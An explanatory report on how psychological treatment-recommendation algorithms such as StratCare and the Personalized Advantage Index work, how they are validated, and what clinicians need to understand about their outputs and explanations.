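# How much psychologists need to understand an AI treatment-recommendation algorithm before using it

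## What does a treatment-recommendation algorithm in psychology do?

A treatment-recommendation algorithm is a computer model that uses a patient's data to suggest which treatment to offer, or how intensive it should be. In psychology the treatments are mostly talking therapies for depression and anxiety, and most of the data come from questionnaires that patients fill in before therapy starts. The idea predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. In 1996 Barber and Muenz combined marital status and two personality styles into a score for choosing between cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and interpersonal therapy, which works on relationships. Neither researchers nor practitioners adopted the score, according to *The Personalized Advantage Index* (DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues, 2014). Since then, large archives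 of treatment records have made such scores much easier to build, and parts of the National Health Service (NHS) in England have tried one in routine care.

Clinicians who receive the algorithm's suggestions usually know a lot about therapy but little about statistical modelling. How much of the model they need to understand depends first on what it computes.

### The decision

England's NHS Talking Therapies programme, formerly called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, receives more than a million referrals a year. It uses stepped care, in which most patients start with a brief treatment and those who remain unwell move up to a longer one. According to *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021), low-intensity treatment consists of up to eight half-hour sessions of guided self-help based on CBT principles, and high-intensity treatment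 consists of up to 20 one-hour sessions of psychotherapy. For high-intensity treatment, the patient and the service also have to choose a type of psychotherapy. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* lists six current options, including CBT, person-centred counselling and interpersonal psychotherapy.

An assessor decides how much therapy to offer and sometimes which therapy. National guidelines settle part of this. For the rest, assessors rely on their own judgement, the patient's wishes, a colleague's advice and the length of the waiting lists, and their decisions differ. Delgadillo, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Case complexity as a guide for psychological treatment selection*, compared past decisions in one English service with those a statistical formula would have made. They agreed 65.6% of the time overall, barely better than chance given how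 many patients start at low intensity anyway. Agreement for individual therapists ranged from 36.5% to 84.7%. These figures show that therapists differed widely from the formula and from one another, but not that the formula was right.

Average results do little to help an assessor choose between therapies. In another English sample, 39.3% of depressed patients recovered with CBT and 43.2% with counselling, a difference that chance could easily produce. An algorithm can do better than random selection only if some patients do better with one therapy and others with the other, and if information on the intake form can be used to distinguish them.

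### From old records to a forecast

A treatment-recommendation algorithm is trained on records of patients whose treatment is over. Delgadillo, Huey and their co-authors had 2,202 such records from a single service, of which 1,512 were complete. They used standard questionnaires to define the outcome the model would predict. For depression this was the PHQ-9, which has nine items and is scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. They counted a patient as improved if the last score was below 10 and at least 6 points lower than the first. Six points is the smallest drop that measurement error is unlikely to explain. The formal name for this outcome is reliable and clinically significant improvement, but this report calls it "remission" for short. The model therefore predicts whether a patient's symptom score will meet these criteria at the last session they attend.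 It does not predict relapse a year later or whether the patient will find the therapy worthwhile.

Next comes the fitting. A regression model gives each item of patient data a weight, adds up the weighted items and searches for the weights that would have predicted the training patients' outcomes with the least error. With many items and a modest number of patients, this search goes wrong in a familiar way: some weights come to reflect accidents of the sample, and the model then does badly on new patients. Penalised regression guards against this by making large weights costly. The computer minimises

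prediction error + λ × (total size of the weights)

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne (2020), in *Targeted Prescription of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Versus Person-Centered Counseling for Depression*, explain the main variants. The LASSO measures size by the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes the weights of weak items to exactly zero, which removes those items from the model. Ridge regression uses the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight but keeps the items in. The elastic net mixes the two. To choose λ, the researchers raise it in small steps, refit the model on a thousand random resamplings of the training records, and take the simplest model whose expected error is close to the lowest.

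Fitting one of these models produces a list of weights. The models in this section first rescale some of the raw scores, so that a step from 5 to 10 on a questionnaire can count differently from a step from 20 to 25, and then add up the weighted scores. They do not resemble the huge neural networks behind a chatbot.

The algorithm then has to be tested on patients whose records were not used to set its weights. In the 2017 study, the researchers fitted the model on a random half of the records and tested it on the other half. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a worse forecast to a randomly chosen patient who did not go into remission than to one who did. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the test half, the AUC was 0.64 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety, so the depression forecast ranks the two patients in the wrong order about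 one time in three.

Two further checks, external validation and calibration, matter to anyone who plans to use the model elsewhere. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a setting that played no part in building it. A random half of one service's records doesn't meet this standard, because it shares therapists, neighbourhoods and record-keeping habits with the half used to build the model. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) note in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* that mental health researchers rarely do external validation. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates, so about 60% of patients with a 60% forecast should recover. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration. A model that halved every patient's true chance of recovery would still rank them all correctly, but a clinician who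 quoted its figures to patients would mislead them all.

To turn a forecast into a recommendation, the designers have to add a rule that matches forecasts to treatments. Two designs are in use.

### StratCare, a prognostic model with rules on top

A prognostic model predicts how a patient will fare, without comparing treatments. The best-tested example in psychological care is StratCare, a web application that an assessor fills in during the first interview. It was developed from the 2017 study, and Delgadillo and colleagues later tested it in a randomised trial in four NHS services. Its inputs are the patient's scores for depression, anxiety and impairment in daily life, a short questionnaire on personality traits, employment status, and race and ethnicity. The 2017 model also used age, which the trial paper does not list. StratCare uses its inputs to calculate the chance of full remission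 after treatment and labels the patient "standard" or "complex". It recommends low-intensity treatment for standard cases and going straight to high-intensity treatment for complex ones.

The 2017 design labels a patient "complex" only if two forecasts, one for depression and one for anxiety, are both worse than their cut-offs. The researchers required both to avoid sending people to long treatments on a false alarm. Someone with a very poor outlook for depression and a middling one for anxiety is therefore labelled "standard", though a therapist who has just heard that person's history might not describe them that way. "Complex" here means a poor statistical outlook based on a handful of measurements, which do not include trauma, risk or a complicated family situation.

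An assessor would be wrong to assume that a "complex" label in the 2017 depression model simply means "severe symptoms". Age, ethnicity and employment alone accounted for 22.5% of that model's explanatory power, compared with 15% for the clinical scores and 14.7% for personality. The rest came from all of them in combination. In the anxiety model, the clinical scores dominated, with 55.9%.

The application also applies some fixed rules on top of the forecast. National guidelines reserve certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, for high-intensity therapy, and the programmers made the application comply. A recommendation of high-intensity treatment can therefore come from a statistical estimate, which a clinician might reasonably doubt in a given case, or from a guideline, in which case the diagnosis is the place to look for a mistake.

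Using the forecast to choose a treatment also assumes that people with a poor outlook gain more from starting with the intensive therapy. A patient could instead have a poor outlook whichever treatment they receive. The 2017 study gave the assumption some support, because complex cases who went directly to high-intensity therapy had about twice the odds of remission from depression of those who reached it after low-intensity therapy. But the study did not randomise those patients, and in the later trial, where StratCare's patients did better overall, the gain among complex cases was not statistically significant.

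*Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) shows that a model can predict improvement without giving a reason to choose one treatment over another. The researchers trained an elastic net on people taking an online CBT course. It explained 18.8% of the variation in improvement among new CBT patients and 17.9% among people on antidepressants. The model mostly predicted who would improve with either treatment, which is useful but gives no reason to prefer the course to the medication. When the researchers retrained it on people who had received only the online course, it explained 19.3% of the variation for CBT and 10.8% for antidepressants, so part of the earlier similarity came from patients who were having both treatments at once.

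### Models that compare treatments

A prescriptive model predicts how the same patient would fare under each of several treatments and recommends the one with the best predicted outcome. It needs some items whose weight depends on the treatment, because an item with the same weight under every treatment changes every prediction equally and cannot affect the choice.

The Personalized Advantage Index made this design popular. DeRubeis and colleagues used data from 154 patients with moderate to severe depression who had been randomised in a trial to CBT or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was depression severity after 16 weeks, rated by a clinician on the Hamilton scale. Four patient characteristics predicted the outcome regardless of treatment: initial severity, chronic depression, age, and score on a brief test of intellectual functioning. Five others interacted with treatment: being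 married, being unemployed, having had more stressful life events and having already tried more antidepressants favoured CBT, while having a personality disorder favoured medication.

For each patient, the researchers fitted the model on the other 153 and made two forecasts, one for the treatment the patient had received and one for the alternative. The index is the difference between them. Their worked example is a 56-year-old with chronic depression, unmarried and out of work, who has tried two antidepressants before. The part of the sum that does not depend on treatment comes to 3.96. CBT subtracts 0.35 from this and medication adds 0.35, giving about 3.6 and 4.3. The model works in square roots of the Hamilton score, so these are squared to give 13.0 points after CBT and 18.6 after medication, an index of 5.6 in favour of CBT. Being unmarried and having few recent life events both counted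 towards medication, but the other three items outweighed them.

The model adds the treatment part before squaring, so the same 0.35 produces a wider gap for a patient whose general outlook is worse. Severity can therefore make the model's choice look more decisive, though it cannot change which treatment the model chooses.

DeRubeis and colleagues treated 3 points on the Hamilton scale as the smallest clinically important difference. For 40% of the patients, the index (the predicted difference between the two treatments) was below 3, and for them the researchers would give the model little weight and choose by cost or preference. Among the other 60%, patients randomly assigned to the treatment the model favoured ended 3.58 points better off than those assigned to the other one. Across the whole sample, the difference was 1.78 points and not statistically significant. The 3.58-point figure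 probably overstates the method's benefit, because the model's nine items were chosen in earlier analyses of the same trial, which included data from every patient later "left out" to test the model. The forecasts were off by 4.9 points on average, more than the average index of 4.2.

Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne used the routine records of 1,435 depressed patients to build an algorithm that recommends either CBT or person-centred counselling. They fitted two elastic-net models on 1,085 training cases, one for each therapy, and subtracted one predicted chance of remission from the other. Each model alone is prognostic, and the subtraction makes the algorithm prescriptive. Disability and living in a deprived area were associated with worse results in CBT but better results in counselling.

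They then tried the algorithm on 350 test cases. It gives a recommendation only when a patient's difference lies well away from the average, and it gave none for 238 of the 350 (68%). Among the other 112, 62.5% of those who had happened to receive the recommended therapy went into remission (40 of 64), against 41.7% of those who had received the other (20 of 48). The odds of remission were 2.33 times higher, but because the groups were small, the confidence interval is wide, from 1.09 to 5.02. The authors call the test sample external, but it came from the same single service as the training data, and they acknowledge that the model's performance elsewhere is unknown. Patients had also chosen their therapy together with an assessor, so the study relied on statistical matching instead of randomisation. The counselling model was trained on only 156 cases. I think the result is a good reason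 to run a trial, which the authors also call for. The trial registry ISRCTN now lists a trial of an application named TherapyMatch-D, which recommends one of these two therapies.

### An invented patient

A small example shows how such a comparison behaves. The model and the patient are both invented, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose the predicted final PHQ-9 score is

CBT: 1 + 0.4 × baseline + 3 × unemployed + 0.5 × traits

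Counselling: 3 + 0.4 × baseline + 1 × unemployed + 0.25 × traits

"Baseline" is the PHQ-9 score at intake, "unemployed" is 1 for someone out of work and 0 otherwise, and "traits" is the number of difficult personality traits, from 0 to 8, on a short questionnaire. The patient has a baseline of 16, no job, and four traits.

| | CBT | Counselling | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a job | 12.4 | 11.4 | Counselling, by 1.0 point |
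| With a job, all else the same | 9.4 | 10.4 | CBT, by 1.0 point |

Lower is better, so the model recommends counselling, and if she has a job the advice flips. Subtracting one formula from the other shows why. CBT minus counselling is −2 + 2 × unemployed + 0.25 × traits, and baseline severity has dropped out. It matters a great deal to each forecast: a patient who starts at 25 will end 6 points higher than one who starts at 10, under either therapy. It does nothing for the choice. A clinician who looked at the biggest influences on the forecast and took them for the reasons behind the recommendation would be mistaken. (The cancellation happens because both formulas give baseline the weight 0.4. In the real CBT-versus-counselling algorithm the weights differ, so severity can play a part.)

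The subtraction also shows that traits, whatever their values, can at most produce a tie between the treatments, so employment alone determines which one this model recommends. Finding work would not necessarily make CBT suit her better, though. The weights reflect which patients did well in the past, and unemployment may be a proxy for something that nobody measured.

A predicted difference of 1.0 point equals one step on one of the nine PHQ-9 questions. Clinicians count a change in one person's score as reliable only if it is at least 6 points. That threshold applies to two measurements of one patient, not two forecasts, but it gives a sense of scale. These formulas cannot produce a gap of more than 2 points for any patient. A 1-point advantage may still be worth taking if both treatments are free and equally available, but it is a poor reason to overrule a patient who dislikes the recommended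 treatment.

If the patient has no job, the model predicts a score above 10 after either therapy, so it recommends counselling while predicting that she will not reach remission. If she has a job, it predicts a score of 9.4 after CBT, a fall of 6.6 points, which counts as remission, and 10.4 after counselling, which does not. The same 1-point gap then looks like the difference between success and failure. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne preferred a yes-or-no outcome partly because a model that predicts scores can label a therapy "optimal" even when it predicts no real improvement. However, a yes-or-no outcome makes patients just either side of the cutoff look more different than they are.

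### Chatbots

Many therapists already take advice from software that doesn't work in any of these ways. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 766 professionals in 30 countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Of these, 54.6% had deliberately used a generative AI tool in their psychotherapy practice, mostly ChatGPT. The most common purpose was help with treatment planning, reported by 175 people (41.9% of the users). About 81% of all respondents had received no professional training on AI in the previous year.

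The survey used a convenience sample, with more than half of respondents from Germany, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Blease and colleagues asked whether respondents had ever used such a tool, so trying one once counts the same as using it daily. They did not ask whether anyone checked the output, and "treatment planning" might mean choosing between therapies or drafting a list of exercises for next week.

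Still, a general-purpose chatbot will answer if a therapist describes a patient and asks whether to offer CBT or counselling. It composes the answer from patterns in an enormous body of text. Nobody fitted it to the outcomes of a known group of therapy patients, and it has no short list of weights to look up. Any percentage it gives is untested unless somebody has separately checked its forecasts against a set of test cases. A clinician using StratCare can find out which questionnaires went in, what counted as remission and how often the forecast failed in the test half. The chatbot's answer is fluent and often includes reasons, but the therapist has none of those facts to judge it by.

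## What does it mean for a clinician to understand an algorithm?

A therapist who says she understands the StratCare algorithm may mean that she knows which questionnaires go into it, that she could calculate its prediction by hand, or only that its recommendation for her last patient made sense to her. Any one of these can be true without the others. Researchers have terms for these different kinds of understanding but use them inconsistently.

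### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is how much of a model's data, design and workings people can inspect. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand the model's inputs, workings and output. An explanation is information shown with a recommendation about why the model produced it.

A model can be interpretable without being transparent, and vice versa. A company could sell a three-line formula that clinicians would easily understand, but keep it secret. Even if a hospital published every weight in a large neural network, its clinicians might still not understand how the model works. Interpretability also depends on the reader, since a regression table that a statistician understands at a glance may mean nothing to a counsellor. Any of these models can come with an explanation, but the explanation can be wrong about what drove the output.

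Much of this vocabulary goes back to two papers on machine learning in general. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, meaning a grasp of how the model works, from explanations that a separate procedure produces afterward. He described three levels of transparency: a person can step through the whole calculation, each input and weight has its own meaning, or the training procedure is well understood. Lipton therefore treats transparency as a kind of interpretability, whereas under the definitions above a fully published model can still be uninterpretable.

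Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. They distinguished three ways to test it: with real users doing the real task, with ordinary people doing a simplified task, and without people, by measuring some property of the model, such as the depth of a decision tree.

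### A proposal for mental health

A 2023 framework for mental health research is meant to clarify these terms. Its proponents reviewed 15 original studies presented as explainable AI in psychiatry. In the studies that used brain scans, researchers almost always called a model explainable because they had run an explanation method on it, without defining the term. The framework replaces "explainable" with "understandable", defined as a function of transparency and interpretability, both in narrower senses than those given above.

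The framework treats a model as a calculation in two steps,

output = g(f(x))

where x is the patient's data, f turns the data into features, and g computes the output from the features. A model is transparent if x and f(x) correspond closely to how people already understand the same information, or if the relationships between them have a clinical meaning. It is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: someone can describe the calculation g in words, its weights have a clinical meaning, or the user can explore how the output changes when the inputs change.

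Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, meets all of them. It adds up the weighted inputs to get a total, s, and converts s to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−s). Each weight determines how much an input changes the odds. If unemployment had a weight of −0.7 in a model of remission, being out of work would multiply the odds of remission by e^−0.7, or about one half. A deep neural network that reads raw brain scans fails at the first step, because its features don't correspond to anything a clinician could name. The framework's proponents would use such a network only for preliminary work, such as scoring how abnormal each brain region looks, and then feed those scores into a simple model.

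The condition about exploring inputs is much easier to meet than the other two. A web page with sliders would meet it, whatever the underlying calculation. A clinician can still learn something from sliders. Anyone who moved baseline severity up and down in the previous section's invented model would soon notice that the recommendation never changed. But a few trials can also mislead clinicians if the model behaves differently for input values they did not try.

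The framework's proponents argue that mental health needs understandable models more than other fields do because symptoms, diagnoses, causes and outcomes are linked only by probabilities, and because one diagnosis can go with many biological findings and one finding with many diagnoses. Clinicians can easily read these probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose 80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs. A clinician whose patient has abnormal beliefs needs the reverse figure, the chance that someone with abnormal beliefs has psychosis. If a clinic sees 100 people with psychosis and 400 with depression, and 10% of those with depression also have abnormal beliefs, then 80 of the 120 people with abnormal beliefs, or 67%, have psychosis. The proponents want models to present their output in the direction the clinician is reasoning, which here is from symptom to diagnosis.

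This is a good argument for knowing exactly what an output refers to, but a weaker one for knowing how the model computes it. Much of general medicine is also probabilistic. Psychotherapy differs more clearly in how predictions can be checked. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a scan can often wait for a biopsy. Therapy for depression has no such test, and the PHQ-9 is often both an input to the model and the measure of whether its forecast was correct.

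### Six things to understand

A clinician can understand at least six things about a treatment-recommendation algorithm: what its output predicts, whose records researchers trained it on, which data it uses, how it combines them, why it made this recommendation for this patient, and how often it is wrong, and for which patients. The invented patient with no job and four difficult personality traits can illustrate these. The model recommended counselling for her and predicted a final score of 11.4.

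Clinicians can easily misread the output because "recommended" sounds like a promise, but the predicted score of 11.4 is still above the cut-off for remission. Real tools also differ in what they count as success. *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, by Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, describes a forecasting model for SilverCloud, an online CBT programme that NHS services use. The model predicts "reliable improvement", which for depression is a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9. Someone who goes from 22 to 14 meets that definition, but would not count as a success for the 2017 model behind StratCare, which also required a final score below 10.

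The training records matter because a model's weights reflect the circumstances of the patients in them. If researchers had built the invented model in a town where a factory had just closed, most of the unemployed patients might have recently lost a job there. The weight on "unemployed" would then reflect their situation rather than that of the patient in the example, who has never been able to work because of a chronic illness. The SilverCloud model has a less obvious limit of this kind. Thieme and colleagues trained it on records from 46,313 people who had a human supporter and had filled in a symptom questionnaire at least twice. People who gave up after the first questionnaire are missing, so the model is a poor guide to who will drop out early.

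A clinician who knows which data a model uses can tell what information she can add to its forecast. The invented model uses severity, employment and traits, so its forecast doesn't account for the death of a patient's mother last month. The SilverCloud model uses only the dates and scores of the depression and anxiety questionnaires, so a supporter who reads in a message that a patient has exams next week knows something the model doesn't include. But if she lowers her expectations below the forecast because the scores have stopped falling, she counts the same evidence twice, since the forecast already uses those scores.

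A clinician can know what data a model uses without knowing how the model combines them. Someone who knew only the three inputs of the invented model could not tell that severity cancels out of the choice. The model's two short formulas also explain why this patient was recommended counselling. CBT starts 2 points ahead, but being out of work takes away 2 and the four traits together take away 1, which leaves counselling ahead by 1. Anyone who knows the formulas can work out the reason for a particular recommendation in this way. The SilverCloud model is a recurrent neural network, which passes a sequence of scores through many layers of weights. A supporter could learn how such networks operate without getting any closer to knowing why one patient's forecast is poor. Finding the reason would require a separate explanation method, which could make its own errors.

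None of this shows how often the model is wrong. Measuring that requires comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. Once a patient has completed three questionnaires, the SilverCloud model's predictions of whether their depression will improve are right 87.8% of the time. The model correctly identifies 95% of the patients who do not improve, but only 66.1% of those who do. These figures imply that about a quarter of the patients improved, so a program that always predicted "no improvement" would have been right for about 75% of them. Out of 1,000 patients, about 250 would improve, and the model would wrongly predict no improvement for about 85 of those.

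Thieme and colleagues chose this balance deliberately. They thought a false alarm was better than telling a supporter that a struggling patient would be fine, because that patient might then miss out on extra help. They also noted that the scores of patients who start with mild symptoms can hardly fall by 6 points, so "unlikely to improve" may describe someone who is already well. The team discussed hiding the forecast in such cases.

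A clinician can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Anyone who has worked through the invented example knows exactly how the model reached its recommendation, but not how often it would be wrong, because nobody has tested it. A supporter who has studied the SilverCloud error rates knows how often that model is wrong without knowing how it reaches its results. Someone who has heard only that "no job" was the main reason for a recommendation knows something true about that patient's case, but may still believe that severity also counted.

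### What clinicians say they want to know

Developers have long guessed at what clinicians want. The team behind MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on bacterial infections, wanted it to explain its conclusions because they expected physicians to reject it otherwise. More recently, researchers have asked clinicians directly. Most of this evidence comes from hospital medicine, and the interviews closest to psychotherapy concern online CBT.

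Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They picked people who were already familiar with machine-learning tools. The interviewers asked them to imagine a tool that contradicted their own view, such as an alarm for an unsuspected cardiac arrest or a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven the prediction, so that they could compare these with their own reasoning and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted a measure of the model's certainty and a warning about when it falls short, for example because it lacked part of the history. They would accept inaccuracy if they knew why it occurred. They liked the idea of seeing similar past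 patients for a difficult diagnosis, but not in an emergency. One senior intensive care doctor wanted to see the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help.

Clinicians who were using a real tool gave somewhat different answers. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two American hospitals. They had used CONCERN for one to six months. This tool estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating from how nurses document care, including how often they record vital signs and what they write in their notes. It marks each patient green, yellow or red, and clicking the colour opens a page showing the five categories of data behind it and the weight of each. The clinicians wanted to know how the score worked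 in general and what had changed it for a particular patient.

The clinicians wanted more detail when more of the decision rested on the score. One physician, who regarded it as an extra data point and a reason to double-check his or her own assessment, was content with a general idea of machine learning. Many of the clinicians also said they would probably rely on such a tool more at night, when they look after more patients and know them less well. By their own reasoning, they would then need to know more about it, but night is also when they are least able to read up on it. Similarly, a psychotherapy service that expects its assessors to follow StratCare's recommendation should explain it to them more fully than a service that offers it as a second opinion.

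Clinicians also disagree about what their job requires. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students in their fourth or fifth year about two imaginary systems, one that guides a surgeon's cuts and one that plans treatment for chronic kidney disease. All the students demanded scientific proof that a system benefits patients. Beyond that, their views split into two lines of argument, though some students made both.

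Funer and colleagues call one group of students "the one relying". These students think a doctor should use a system if it has been shown to improve decisions on average, and accept that it will sometimes fail. The doctor needs to know the system's benefits and risks, in order to inform the patient, and that a competent authority has checked the evidence. A second group, "the one controlling", thinks the doctor must also catch the system's mistakes in individual cases. That takes a basic knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the training data and their limits, and some grasp of how the system reached its recommendation. Some in this group said the doctor also needs enough clinical experience to manage without the system. The two groups also assign blame differently. If a recommendation causes harm, the first group would not hold the doctor responsible for following it, as long as the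 doctor had told the patient about the possible harms beforehand. The second group would, if the doctor should have noticed the error. The students in both groups had spent only months on hospital wards and had never used such a system.

Of these groups, the SilverCloud supporters are the closest to practising therapists. Most people in this role are psychology graduates with further training in brief CBT-based treatment. They spend 10 to 15 minutes reviewing each patient's progress and writing a personal message. Thieme and colleagues interviewed 15 supporters about their work, then showed five mock-ups of the forecast to 13 supporters from one NHS trust, seven of whom they had already interviewed.

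These supporters wanted something they could read at a glance, and they liked a small bar with a short verbal label best. Most thought that a table of several outcomes, a comparison with similar patients and a dashboard of their whole caseload were overwhelming or too slow to read, though some valued the comparison because it tied the forecast to people who had used the programme. They disagreed about percentages. Several wanted them because "likely" and "very likely" were too vague, but one expected to get stuck on the difference between 95% and 98%, and another objected that a percentage "doesn't tell me what I need to do". The designers settled on five boxes running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with the percentages in a drop-down menu.

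The supporters also feared that a busy or inexperienced supporter would accept the forecast without thinking, or would give up on a patient whose forecast was poor. Most said that they would treat it as one piece of information among several, but one would trust a sufficiently accurate forecast over their own intuition unless there was a very good reason not to.

Some researchers use questionnaires to measure trust instead of understanding. Kleine (2023), in *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, surveyed 206 psychology students and psychotherapists in training, mostly in Germany and Britain. They viewed slides explaining two tools and then rated each one. One tool gives therapists feedback on their interviewing technique, and the other derives a mood score from a patient's voice to help decide whom to treat first. Trust did not predict whether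 participants intended to use either tool once the analysis controlled for how useful they found it, what people important to them would think, and several other attitudes.

Taken alone, trust correlated strongly with the intention to use the tools, at 0.66 for the feedback tool and 0.72 for the mood score, so we can't conclude that it is irrelevant. People who trusted a tool also tended to find it useful, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.77, and a statistical model has difficulty separating the effects of two attitudes that are so closely related. Understanding correlated much more weakly with intention, at 0.08 and 0.15. Kleine measured it with a single question that asked respondents to rate their own understanding from 1 to 6. The average ratings were 4.2 and 4.5, and nobody checked whether they were accurate.

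### Wanting information and needing it

These answers are useful to anyone designing an on-screen display, because a supporter with 15 minutes for each patient will not study a page of statistics, however good it is. But the answers are much weaker evidence about what a clinician needs to know to act well.

The answers depend on the situation. The Toronto clinicians, who were imagining a tool, wanted to see how certain its output was. None of the CONCERN users asked for a certainty score or any other measure of accuracy, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they agreed that one would help. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because they asked about a tool in actual use. Their interviewees may also have held back some criticism because they knew the interviewer was on the CONCERN team.

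Clinicians can also want an explanation that no display could accurately give. Many CONCERN users wanted to know which single value had turned a patient yellow or red, but the score combines many items, and often no single one is responsible. In those cases, naming one would be inaccurate, even though it would probably please users.

The CONCERN users mostly judged the tool by whether it agreed with them, rather than by accuracy figures. Clinicians in Toronto similarly told Tonekaboni and colleagues that their continued use of a tool would depend on whether it matched their expectations and the patient's condition. Judging a tool this way counts against it when the clinician is wrong and the tool is right. Some nurses also changed what they wrote in the records, or said they would, so that the score would reflect their own impression of the patient. To the extent that this works, they learn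 less from the score.

Even a clinician who asks for an accuracy figure may misinterpret it. One SilverCloud supporter reasoned that the forecast would be wrong about one time in ten and was happy with that. That figure is roughly right across all patients, but the forecast is wrong for one in three of those who go on to improve.

None of these five studies tested whether clinicians would notice a wrong recommendation when given the information they had asked for.

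## What kinds of explanation can a clinician be shown, and what can each one reveal?

Software can explain a recommendation by displaying the model's weights, charting how much each fact about the patient counted, or describing what would have changed the advice. It can also retrieve similar past patients, show how uncertain the forecast is, cite a clinical rule, or write out reasons in prose. These explanations give different information, so a clinician can get two different accounts of the same recommendation that are both correct.

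An explanation can also be false. A faithful explanation correctly states what caused the model's output, whether or not it sounds plausible. If a model recommended counselling because of a patient's postcode, an explanation that cited her recent bereavement would sound more plausible to a therapist but would be unfaithful.

### The model's own weights

In a small regression model, the weights can serve as the explanation. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, tried to keep this advantage in a model with 91 inputs, built for a Danish public service that offers online CBT for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias such as fear of heights. Few clinicians could make sense of 91 weights at once, so the researchers made the calculation resemble ordinary questionnaire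 scoring. The model multiplies the answers on each questionnaire by learned weights and adds them up into a score. It then weights these scores, along with facts such as previous diagnoses and source of income, and converts the totals into four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each treatment.

The weights show how much each factor counts in the model's recommendations for patients in general, and a clinician can look through them for anything odd. In this model, drug use makes a recommendation of panic treatment less likely, which a psychologist might want to question. The weights also show that the model scores the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, in an unusual way. The items normally count equally, but the model puts almost all the weight on two, trouble relaxing and uncontrollable worry. High scores on only the other five would barely raise a patient's "GAD-7" score in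 the model.

However, the weights can't show whether the model learned to recommend the right treatment. This model learned from 801 patients to predict which treatment the service's psychologists had chosen. When the researchers tested it on another 267, its balanced accuracy was 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rates for the four treatments, so the small specific-phobia group counts as much as the large depression group. A hit means the model agreed with the psychologists, who had also interviewed the patients and read their written comments. The model does not predict who will recover. If the psychologists regularly sent some patients to the wrong programme, the model would learn to do the same, and its weights would accurately show how it made those recommendations but not that they were wrong.

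When inputs overlap, the weights also depend on chance differences between training runs. Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times. The largest positive weight for depression was on the PHQ-9 score in 21 runs and on a previous diagnosis of depression in the other nine. They used the LASSO penalty, which tends to keep one of two overlapping inputs and drop the other. This makes the model easier to read, because six inputs account for 80% of the weight for each treatment, compared with up to 11 under the ridge penalty. But an input missing from the chart may matter as much clinically as the one the model kept.

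### Feature contributions

A feature contribution is how much one item of a patient's data moved the prediction away from the average. The best-known way to calculate it is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the model received a patient's data one item at a time, its prediction would start at the average for all patients and move up or down with each new item. The size of a move can depend on which items came earlier, so the Shapley rule averages an item's effect over every possible order. The contributions and the average add up to the patient's prediction.

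For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and the rule reduces to

contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

The invented patient from the first section is unemployed and has four difficult personality traits. The model's forecast for CBT minus its forecast for counselling was −2 + 2 × unemployed + 0.25 × traits, and a positive result favours counselling. Suppose 20% of the service's patients are unemployed and the average patient has four traits. The average difference is then −2 + 0.4 + 1 = −0.6, which slightly favours CBT. This patient's unemployment adds 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 to that average, and her four traits add 0.25 × (4 − 4) = 0. The total is +1.0, so the model recommends counselling.

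A clinician might conclude from the zero that traits play no part in the recommendation. In fact, if the patient had no difficult traits, the two therapies would tie. The contribution is zero because she has an average number of them. The Danish model's charts use a different calculation, multiplying each weight by the patient's value without subtracting the average. The two methods explain the same recommendation differently:

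| Calculation | Starting point | No job | Four traits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × value | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight × (value − average) | −0.6 | +1.6 | 0 | +1 |

Both rows are correct. The SHAP figures also depend on which patients the software averages over. In a clinic where 80% of patients are out of work, the average difference would be +0.6, and this patient's unemployment would contribute only 0.4, even though her data, the model and the recommendation would be the same.

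The clinician also has to know which output the chart explains. Severity can have the longest bar in a chart of the CBT forecast, but it has no bar in a chart of the difference between the therapies because it cancels out of this model's choice.

A contribution chart works well for spotting wrong data and surprising inputs. A therapist who sees a long bar for unemployment but knows that the patient works full time has found a mistake. The chart doesn't show how often the model is right.

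The +1.6 is unemployment's contribution to the model's calculation, and it also doesn't show that unemployment has a causal effect. The bar would be just as long if unemployment were only a proxy for something else, such as living far from the clinic.

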